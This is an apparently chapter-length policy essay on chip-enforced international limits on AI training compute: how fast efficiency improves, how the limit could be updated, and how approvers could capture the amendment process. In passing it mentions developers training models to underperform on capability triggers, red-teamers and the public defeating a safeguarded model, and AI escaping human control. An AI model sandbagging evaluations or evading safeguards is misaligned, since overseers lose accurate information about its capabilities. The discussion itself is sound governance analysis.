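Approvers could store a formula on the chips that lowers the compute limit automatically, let a secretariat adjust the limit, renegotiate it at fixed intervals, or tie it to tests of what models can do. In each case they need some idea of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. Recent estimates for language models range from a factor of about 3 to 60 per year.

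### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers usually pick a test score and compare how much compute older and newer models needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

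For language models, many policy papers rely on a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The study looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data.

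Some later estimates of efficiency gains are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, which allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same test. Its estimate, though higher, is broadly consistent with earlier ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about a sixfold gain a year.

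The highest estimates come from MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the further training a model receives after pretraining. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold each year, and a subjectively weighted average of the lines implies 60-fold. The post gives a forecast of about 20-fold for the following year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

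The post may overstate the gain. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Many recent models also work through a problem at length before answering, which moves part of the compute from training to use.

Catch-up progress, meaning how quickly followers become able to match existing capabilities with few resources, is roughly what a compute limit has to account for. But followers can learn from the leaders' models, for example by training on those models' answers. If a limit held, followers would have no new, stronger models to learn from, so catch-up progress might slow.

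All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold, and that better data may explain most of the progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that Hernandez and Brown's method could give results that differ by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the researcher chose an easy or difficult target score.

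### A limit that falls by formula

A simple indexed limit is T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ, where T₀ is the initial limit, t is the number of years elapsed, and g is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly factor (g) | Limit after one year | Limit after three years | Time until the limit reaches 2 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.6 years |
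| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² | 2.2 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months |

After three years, the limits in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 8,000. The lowest would be too low to be practical, since a single H100 could exceed it in a day and a half.

The last column shows when the limit would become very hard to police. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, because few individuals own that many and smaller groups are harder to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they perform roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Once the limit drops below that, their owner could break it within a year without using a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent of full speed, which gives 5 × 10²³ FLOP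 a year. On those assumptions, the limit would become very hard to police three to ten months sooner, depending on g.

Chips with guarantee processors would enforce a very low limit even on someone who owned only a few of them. The limit would be harder to enforce on older AI chips and on consumer graphics cards, which Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that if progress continues, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible eventually, for instance if one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

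Large hidden sites may be a problem much sooner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be before inspectors can no longer find it. Satellites can reliably spot one with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but at 1,000 the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. At 40 percent of full speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. If its chips had no guarantee processors, a site that satellites could easily miss could therefore start running on the day the agreement began and pass a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. The satellite estimate rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

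### Where proposals and laws start

The formula also needs a starting value. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which focus on verification and set no threshold. The other four include *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above |
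|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, which equals more than six years of progress at a rate of 3x per year, or 20 months at 60x per year. The speed limits also matter, because a run at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the full speed of about 10,000 H100s, would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

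Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP because it was slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the methods of the time, and they wanted to leave some room for better methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

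Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, rather than to ban training. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Such a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, which either can extend to six. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose the risks the law is meant to address.

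California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines frontier models using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change it. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ operations.

The EU's method is faster, which matters because the compute needed to match a given model falls over time. By August 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force, matching a 2024 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP if it fell by a factor of 6. Both figures are well below the Act's threshold.

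### What a count of training compute misses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can further improve a model after training by letting it use more compute for inference, which is the process of answering questions. Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that using 10 to 100 times more compute for training can reduce the compute needed for inference by about a factor of ten. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP for training could approach the performance of a model trained with 10²⁵ or more by using ten times as much compute for each answer. That would be too expensive for a popular chatbot, but perhaps not for a laboratory or an army with a few important questions.

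Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, causes a similar problem. The shared log that Petrie and Aarne propose could detect some of it, because the record of the larger model's training would accompany its answers from chip to chip. Answers copied from a website, or from a machine without a guarantee processor, would be outside data with no such record.

A lower limit on training does little about either problem unless the approvers know how large the gains are. The four designs differ mainly in who measures the gains and who can respond to them.

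### A formula stored on the chip

If the file that approvers sign contains T₀, g and a start date, each guarantee processor can work out the current limit from its own clock. The limit then falls without new signatures, even if the approvers are deadlocked. Approvers who want to stop the decline have to collect signatures, whereas under a fixed limit that task falls to those who want a lower one. If four of five approvers must sign a new formula, any two can keep the old one running by refusing to sign.

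Nobody can manipulate a fixed g after the approvers have signed, because the calculation uses no measurements. It also doesn't depend on anyone's secrets. But any error in g compounds. If the formula uses 3 and the true rate is 6, the limit is 8 times too high after three years. If the true rate is 16, it is about 150 times too high. Even in the 2024 study of pretraining, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from a halving every 4.5 months to one every 14.3 months. Over three years, the limit should therefore fall by a factor of between 6 and 256.

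Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. A formula that lowers the threshold by a factor of 3 each year would take almost two years to catch up with one such discovery.

The agreement might itself change g, the rate of algorithmic progress, so a value based on the years before it is a poor guide to the years after. Researchers who could not run larger experiments would have more reason to get the most out of small ones, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests. However, the same paper argues that progress so far has mostly favored large runs, so efficiency gains at the frontier might not carry over to runs below a limit. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances have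 historically taken a lot of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, a limit would slow progress, though AI systems that did research could speed it up again.

The approvers could instead have g measured every year, as statistics offices measure inflation, and have the result signed so that the chips accept it. This would correct old errors but give companies a reason to manipulate the measurement. A company whose runs are close to the limit would gain by hiding an efficient model, because publishing it would lower the limit. A company with so little compute that its runs are far below the limit would gain by publishing a low-compute model trained to do well on the chosen tests. Governments would also argue over which tests to use and which score to aim for, and these choices could change the result tenfold.

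Secrecy makes a public index unreliable even if everyone is honest, because an index built from published results could miss the best methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared improvements made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it studied, while methods particular to one developer changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61.

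### A secretariat that adjusts within a band

Unlike a formula, a secretariat could use judgment. It could respond within weeks to an advance like the transformer, leave out a suspicious test result, or lower the limit further after learning that a model does much better when given more time to answer. Scher and colleagues expect their Technical Body to track any algorithmic progress that occurs despite the restrictions, using its access to reported runs, and to adjust the limits accordingly. Signed statements from the chips would add exact compute figures, which outside researchers now often have to estimate.

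This gives the secretariat a better view of secret methods, but its decisions could reveal them. If it cut the limit sharply a month after testing one company's model, rivals would guess that the company had found something important. The secretariat could hide the cause by making changes only on fixed dates, but it would then react more slowly. It would still know nothing about methods that a developer had kept out of its declared runs.

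States can limit the secretariat's discretion by setting a band within which it may move the threshold, as they might when they let fewer approvers change a parameter within an agreed range. But the band also goes out of date. A threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and falls in step with algorithmic progress would reach a floor of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 months if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, 15 months if they become 6 times as efficient, and less than 7 months if they become 60 times as efficient. A band that lasted five years at the 6-fold rate would have to cover a factor of nearly 8,000, which would hardly restrict the secretariat.

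The band itself could move. For example, the secretariat might have to lower the limit by a factor of between 2 and 10 each year. Formulas would then set the edges of the band, and the official would choose a limit within it. After three years, the limit could be anywhere from one-eighth to one-thousandth of its starting value, so governments would still care a lot about who held the job. They could add a period for objections, but companies and their governments would then lobby the secretariat before every announcement.

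### Negotiation at fixed intervals

Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep renegotiating which chips need guarantee processors and how large a group of chips without them may be. A country able to make its own chips could ignore a threshold it disliked, so these thresholds hold only while governments agree on them. Aarne and Petrie would tighten them if small groups of chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected, and loosen them if oversight worked well.

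The faster AI progresses, the more often governments would have to renegotiate the limit on training. If progress weakens a fixed limit by a factor of 6 each year, the limit would weaken by a factor of 216 between conferences held three years apart. Keeping that change below a factor of ten would require a meeting at least every 15 months, or every two years if the yearly factor were 3. If the yearly factor were 60, governments would have to meet about twice a year and agree each time. If they failed to agree, the old limit would stay in place and keep weakening, which favors whoever wants the least restraint.

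Negotiators can consider inference, distillation and anything else they know about, and companies have no index to distort. But the negotiators will misrepresent their own positions. Suppose D's developers have a secret training method that needs one-sixtieth of the usual compute. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they can train a model that would take their rivals 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. D may then argue for a low limit because it holds back everyone else, and still sound responsible. The other governments cannot tell from D's position whether it is worried about AI or already has a technical lead.

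Combining a formula with negotiation would solve some of these problems. The chips could follow a cautious formula between conferences, and each conference could reset the limit and the rate. If a conference failed to agree, the limit would keep falling, which would give the states with leading developers a reason to attend. But those states might refuse to join on those terms, and if g were too high, they would be under pressure to accept almost anything.

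### Triggers tied to tested capabilities

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute went into it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A trigger would instead depend on tests of existing models. If tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could carry out a serious cyberattack alone, the agreement would lower the limit to, say, 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips can't evaluate such a test, so someone would have to sign the result.

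Of the four designs, only this one measures the danger directly. Testers can give a model tools and plenty of time to answer, so they can measure gains from inference. They can test any model they have, whether it learned from raw data or from a larger model, and even if its training method is secret.

The first dangerous model already exists by the time its test result triggers a change in the threshold. Setting the trigger below the dangerous level of capability would help, but how far below again depends on how fast capabilities grow. Developers can also train a model to do badly on the test, or tune its successor to stop just short of the trigger. Keeping the tests secret would make this harder, but governments would then have to accept a new limit based on evidence they cannot see.

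A single capability score hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues' scale predicts most test scores fairly well, but they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the scores that models can reach with a given amount of pretraining. On four of six tests, earlier models' results predicted later models' results well, but in mathematics the best attainable scores kept rising. A trigger based on an average could miss an advance in the subject that mattered. Separate triggers for cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research would be safer, though they would give governments more tests to dispute.

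For a first agreement, a stored formula with a modest g seems the best fallback if negotiations deadlock, with a secretariat able to adjust the threshold further when tests show an unexpected jump. The parties would still need a conference, because a three-year-old estimate of g could be wrong by more than any sensible band allows.

### Raising the limit

The growth of ordinary AI creates pressure to raise a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A reporting duty set at 10²⁵ FLOP, which once covered a handful of companies, could soon apply to dozens, many of them building models that others had surpassed years earlier.

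Aarne and Petrie suggest that those followers may not be a worry, because better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defenses. An agreement might then only need to govern the frontier as it moves. A reporting threshold that started at 10²⁵ and rose fivefold a year with the largest runs would reach 1.25 × 10²⁷ after three years. The formula with g = 3 would instead lower it to 3.7 × 10²³, a threshold more than 3,000 times lower.

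A rising threshold is used to identify the leading developers, while a falling one is used to keep a fixed capability out of reach. A rising threshold works for reports and safety tests but makes no sense for a ban, because the ban itself sets the largest permitted run that the threshold is supposed to follow. Relying on a rising threshold also assumes that defenders get the stronger models first and use them well, which is doubtful for biological weapons.

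Exceptions are an alternative to a higher limit. Scher and colleagues would let the Technical Body authorize larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, though the United States or China could veto them. A chip can't reliably recognize a medical model, so the exception would probably be a signed permission for one run, with inspectors checking what the developer actually trained.

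Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what conditions should be met before states raise a limit for everyone. None of the eight arms-control and environmental regimes in the study specifies a condition for ending its restrictions because they have achieved their purpose. Finke grades possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether states can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

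| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defenses have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

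The condition that best tracks the danger is also the hardest to define. States could ask a council of experts whether safety research has advanced enough, but the experts and the governments may weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently. A more exact condition might require a powerful model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to defeat one such safeguarded system. None succeeded on all ten tasks, but when the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days.

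Both supporters and opponents of the limit could manipulate any of these conditions. Companies would try to satisfy the wording whether or not the danger had fallen, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A fixed period is harder to manipulate, but developers who expected the limit to end could spend the final year preparing enormous training runs.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization works out the conditions, which would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke assumes that no one can switch off another state's chips. On chips that enforce rules, the approvers would have to decide in advance whether the limit would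 lapse or stay in force if they failed to agree in the fifth year.

Finke imagines raising the limit gradually, so that testers could examine each new generation of models before the next increase. If they found a dangerous model, the approvers could lower the limit again, but the model would still exist. Scher and colleagues point out that states would then have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require much more intrusive checks.

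## Capture by one party and limits on the amending power

A state that argues for a low compute limit may fear AI, or it may have a secret method that lets its own developers need less compute. The other approvers could be right to sign in either case, because a lower limit may reduce the danger whatever the state's motive. A worse problem is an update that helps one state, does little to reduce the danger and still gets the required signatures.

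### What counts as capture

Capture means using a formally valid procedure to make rules serve one party at the expense of the agreed purpose. The party can be a state, a company or several states acting together. In the examples below, any four of five approvers, A to E, can pass an update.

| Example | Follows the procedure | Serves the agreed purpose | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| D tampers with its chips to train above the limit | No | No | Cheating |
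| D's engineers convince the others that a test is faulty, and they drop it | Yes | Yes | Legitimate influence |
| New evidence of danger leads four approvers to lower the limit, which costs D money | Yes | Yes | Ordinary majority rule |
| Four approvers exaggerate a danger in order to slow D's chips | Yes | No | Capture |

The answers in the third column depend on how precisely the treaty states its purpose. Aarne and Petrie want any agreement to deal explicitly and exclusively with genuine threats to international security. That limit is still broad, since a government may regard a rival's growing economy as a threat to its security. A narrower purpose, such as preventing the training of models that nobody can control, would make capture easier to recognize. It would also make the chips harder to use against dangers that the negotiators hadn't thought of.

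### A rule that slows one state's chips

Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one state. Suppose companies in state D can't buy the fastest chips, so they link large numbers of slower ones with unusually fast connections. An update then halves the speed of every chip whose connections exceed a certain bandwidth. The update doesn't mention D, but it covers 80 percent of D's chips and 10 percent of everyone else's. D loses 40 percent of its computing power, while the others lose 5 percent.

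This rule could be justified. If tests had shown that guarantee processors undercount FLOP on fast connections, it would make sense to slow those chips until engineers had fixed the counter, and D would have been unlucky. If the tests were inconclusive and four approvers preferred to be careful, D would have lost an ordinary vote. But if the four knew that the counter worked and wanted D's companies to fall behind, they would have captured the process.

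The signed file would be the same in all three cases, so nobody could identify capture by reading the code. D could look for other evidence by proposing a milder remedy, such as counting every operation on the affected chips twice, and seeing whether the others accepted it. It could also ask for the slowdown to end on the day the counter passed its tests. If approvers refused both proposals without a technical reason, that would suggest another motive but not prove one.

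### Signers who act together

A coalition with enough signatures can pass such a rule without breaking any others. Something similar happened at the National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were about to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. According to the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, one company's recruits included staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

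The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had not violated its rules, although they had circumvented them. The safety argument against plastic, that burning conduit might give off toxic fumes, also had a scientific basis. A jury nevertheless awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, and the Supreme Court held that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law.

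An outvoted state would probably have no comparable remedy. Governments seldom let a court decide questions of national security, and D's developers could lose a year while an arbitrator heard the case. D is better protected by the need for four governments to keep a shared secret and agree on how to divide the gains, though that protection is weak if the four are already allies.

### Control of the draft

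Whoever writes a rule can make it favor one party without persuading others that it should. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The evidence is stronger for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST published in 2006 and the international standards organization ISO also adopted.

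The method relies on two fixed constants. Someone who chose both could keep a secret number that links them and use it to predict the generator's output from a short sample. This would help them break any encryption that depended on the generator. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 newspapers reported, from leaked documents, that the NSA had written the standard and promoted it. NIST removed the method from its recommendations the next year. Anyone could read the whole standard, including the constants, but couldn't tell from it whether somebody held the secret number.

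The history of the other standard, DES, is a reason not to assume the worst. The NSA helped design it in the 1970s, and critics suspected that its tables of numbers hid a weakness. Around 1990, cryptographers learned that the tables protected against a kind of attack that wasn't publicly known when the standard came out. However, the short key that the NSA favored did make DES easier to break.

Updates to AI chips would contain many numbers that few people could check. Drafters can make some constants trustworthy by deriving them from a public formula, so that nobody can choose them. This doesn't work for a classifier that detects forbidden training, because its numbers come from examples. An official who selected the examples could make the classifier treat normal work at D's laboratories as suspicious. Before signing, each approver would have to test the classifier on its own developers'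 work, and would need enough engineers to do so.

### Pressure on weaker approvers

The dispute over a carbon price for shipping shows how a powerful state can influence votes from outside the meeting room. In April 2025, 63 members of the International Maritime Organization supported the plan and 16 opposed it. AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) reports that on 10 October the United States promised to fight the plan by "imposing costs on countries if they support" it. A week later, members voted to postpone the plan.

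The threatened penalties might have included tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* adds sanctions and visa restrictions. *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the threats were aimed especially at developing countries and those most vulnerable to climate change. Only 49 members then voted against the delay.

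It is hard to say how many votes the American threats changed. Cyprus, Greece and Malta had threatened to break with the rest of the European Union, and many governments that had not declared a position voted for delay. The United States could also legitimately oppose a charge that it thought would hurt its consumers. But a government that votes against a rule because it can't afford American tariffs hasn't changed its mind about shipping or the climate, so the result doesn't reliably show what members thought of the plan.

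Similar threats could work well against approvers of chip rules. The signatures in Petrie and Aarne's program include the signers' names, so a powerful state would know whom to punish. If twenty small states shared one key, their joint signature might not reveal which of them had taken part. A state that had threatened or bribed them then couldn't check whether it had worked. However, voters in those countries might not know what their own governments had signed either.

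### Changing who approves

An update can also change the list of approvers. Suppose this takes four of five signatures, like any other update, and A persuades B, C and E to admit two of A's allies, F and G, by arguing that more countries deserve a say. If the requirement stays at four, A, F and G need only one more signature to pass any update, and blocking one takes four refusals instead of two. Raising the requirement to six of seven would allow two refusals to block an update, as before.

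The International Whaling Commission shows how new members can shift the votes in a body with open membership. Any state can join, including one with no coast, and changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes. Opponents of whaling encouraged other countries to join, and membership more than doubled in the four years before the Commission voted for a ban on commercial whaling in 1982, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions. Japan later gave aid to several small countries that joined and voted with it, though it denied buying their votes. In 2006 Japan's side won a vote of 33 to 32 on a nonbinding declaration against the ban.

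Pro-whaling and anti-whaling countries each thought the other side had captured the International Whaling Commission. Its founding treaty aims both to conserve whales and to allow the orderly development of the whaling industry, so each side could claim to be defending the treaty's purpose. A chip agreement that promised both to prevent dangerous AI and to spread AI's benefits would be open to the same dispute.

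Approvers could also remove a member. A, B, C and E might drop D and require three of the remaining four signatures, after which A, B and C could drop E. If E expects this, it has a good reason to protect D.

### A veto over repairs

If amendments required unanimity, a state that had secretly escaped the rules could veto an amendment to fix them. Unlike breaking the rules, which is cheating, this veto is a form of capture because the amendment procedure allows it.

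Such a state could hide its real reason by asking for more tests or objecting to another part of the file, as a careful and honest approver might. Russia's veto of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea would be a close parallel if Western governments are right that Russia wanted to hide its own arms purchases.

Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make chips that enforce rules unacceptable to many important states. Putting guarantee processors from rival blocs in each device would help, since a single flaw would be less likely to defeat them all.

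### Computing that no update can forbid

Several proposals would limit what approvers can do even if they have all the signatures. One is the baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights because it would always permit some forms of computing. For example, a chip could allow any work if it confirmed that it belonged to a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside world. Aarne and Petrie would roughly match the size of these clusters to the computing power that malicious people could get anyway, such as from consumer chips. Governments then couldn't use the chips to suppress every small model they disliked.

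This protects individuals and small laboratories better than it protects states. If an update slowed D's chips, D could still run as many small clusters as it wanted, but it couldn't combine them to train a frontier model.

The main objection is that owners could refuse to install repairs, so flaws in the baseline would remain. The permitted cluster size has the same problem. A cluster of 16 H100 chips can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its level each year, then four years later the same cluster could achieve in a year what took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If it fell to a sixth each year, the figure would be 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The approvers would want to shrink the permitted clusters, but owners would have little reason to agree.

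The baseline could instead be so strict that even a serious flaw would do little harm. Petrie and Aarne describe a minimal version that partly slows the chip and that nobody can revoke. They point out that allowing too much would make the agreement ineffective, while allowing too little would leave owners hardly better off than with no baseline.

The second proposal is to permanently permit particular workloads. Authorities would sign a specific model with specific safeguards, or a common scientific simulation, and chips would always be able to run it. A hospital could keep using an approved model even if its government was in dispute with every other approver. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if most popular models had such permission, chips that only run finished models might not need operating licenses at all.

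However, people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release. If someone found that an approved model could help to make a weapon, the approvers could not withdraw their permission. The process for granting permanent permission could also be unfair. A, B, C and E could approve the models that their own hospitals use and keep postponing approval of D's. Letting each state approve its own workloads would protect D from this, but Petrie and colleagues warn that states might then exempt themselves from the international rules.

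If a permission covers an exact file, a hospital that corrects an error in its model needs new permission for the corrected file. It would have to either keep using a model with a known fault or depend on the approvers again.

### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet requires every update to permit everything the previous version of the ruleset permitted. If Pₜ is the set of computations that version t permits, the requirement is Pₜ ⊆ Pₜ₊₁. The update that slowed D's chips would not meet it.

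A guarantee processor could apply this test to a parameter but not to new code. If updates were voluntary, owners would apply the test themselves.

The main objection to limiting the amending power is that the approvers can't ban a type of training that later proves disastrous. They also can't add new kinds of enforcement, such as operating licenses, to chips that shipped without them.

A ratchet also doesn't prevent capture by exemption. Suppose all chips start with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and four approvers raise it to 10²⁵ for every chip except those with fast connections. No one has lost any permission, but D's rivals can now train models with ten times as much compute as D can. In a race, that may hurt D as much as a new restriction would.

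Even the promise not to tighten the rules may protect owners less than it appears to. Aarne and Petrie describe research chips that would not send advanced models to any device that couldn't attest to a recent enough version of its firmware. An owner could keep the old version forever but would not receive the new models. This would give approvers some way to respond to new dangers, but would also let them pressure owners into accepting rules that the ratchet was supposed to prevent.

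### Rules about future rules

A ratchet is one example of a rule about future rules. If chips could reject abusive updates themselves, states might worry less about being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie think this would make k-of-n approval more acceptable, but they doubt that anyone can write a precise technical version of a principle such as "don't put particular states at a disadvantage".

Designers could make chips reject any update that refers to a chip's location or serial number. That would stop the crudest discrimination, but it would also rule out measures against smuggled chips. It wouldn't help D either, because the update that slowed D's chips referred only to bandwidth.

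The designers could instead look at effects, and reject any update that reduces one approver's computing power by more than twice the percentage it reduces any other's. This test would block the update against D, which would lose 40 percent while the others lost 5 percent. But it would also block the same update if the chips were being slowed because their counters really were faulty. A state could also protect a dangerous practice by making sure that nobody else adopted it, since a ban would then affect only that state. The chips would also need reliable figures for how much computing power each state had.

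Rules about procedure are easier to write in code. A chip can reject any new restriction that has no expiry date or that takes effect less than 60 days after appearing in a trusted log. Such rules don't guarantee fairness, but they give an outvoted state time to object and force the majority to renew its decision. They would also slow the response to an emergency, and an exception for emergencies would need someone to declare the emergency.

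### Changing the approval rule itself

If the approval rule protects everyone, states will want to make it especially hard to change. Lawyers call a clause entrenched when the constitution makes it harder to amend than the rest. In *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, Suber uses "self-entrenchment" for a clause whose own words protect it.

The amendment article of the United States Constitution provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it doesn't expressly protect that provision from amendment. Some scholars therefore think the other states could first repeal the protection by an ordinary amendment and then take away a state's equal vote. Chips would have the same gap if four approvers could replace the code that requires five signatures.

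It is less clear whether an amendment rule can be used to amend itself at all. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that this involves a contradiction, and *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (Suber, 1990) examines the puzzle at length. The same argument could be made about an amendment rule enforced by chips.

1. The current rule is that an update is valid if, and only if, four of five approvers sign it.
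2. Four approvers sign an update under which future updates are valid if, and only if, all five sign.
3. The new rule is valid because the current rule makes it so.
4. But the two rules disagree about which updates are valid, so the new rule contradicts the premise from which its own validity follows.

Ross's solution was to assume a higher, unamendable and unwritten rule that people should obey the existing authority until it names a successor. Suber describes this rule as an invisible, immutable amendment clause, and prefers an explanation based on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In that explanation, a new amendment rule becomes law because officials and citizens accept it, whether or not it follows logically from the old one.

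The contradiction causes no problem for a chip because the chip applies the two rules at different times. It checks the update under the old rule, installs it and uses the new rule from then on. The chip's permanent startup code, which runs whatever version the last valid update installed, would be a physical counterpart to Ross's unchangeable rule. But nothing on the chip corresponds to Hart's acceptance. Judges and civil servants might refuse to apply an outrageous constitutional amendment passed by four governments, but a chip would immediately apply an update with four valid signatures. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance which changes should be impossible.

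Suber also distinguishes a self-embracing amending power, which can permanently limit or abolish itself, from a continuing one, which can't. Later holders of a continuing power therefore have as much power as earlier ones.

If the approvers' amending power is self-embracing, meaning they can use it to limit the power itself, a temporary majority can make its rule permanent. A, B, C and E could sign one file that slows D's chips and raises the requirement for all later updates to five signatures. D would gain a veto over new rules, but any one of the four could then keep the slowdown in place by refusing to sign its repeal. If the power is continuing, meaning they can't limit its future use, no majority can do this, but the approvers also can't bind themselves never to slow D's chips.

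Designers could prevent this trick by requiring max(k₁, k₂) signatures to change the requirement from k₁ to k₂. Raising it from four to five, or lowering it from five to four, would then take five signatures. The four could still slow D's chips, but a different group of four could later undo the decision.

If changing the approval rule requires unanimity, a state that abuses its position can block its own removal. The approvers could exclude the accused state from that vote, but an ally might still block the removal. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously breached the Union's values, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other. If the approvers required only a large majority, they could more easily expel a dishonest state, but also one that was merely inconvenient.

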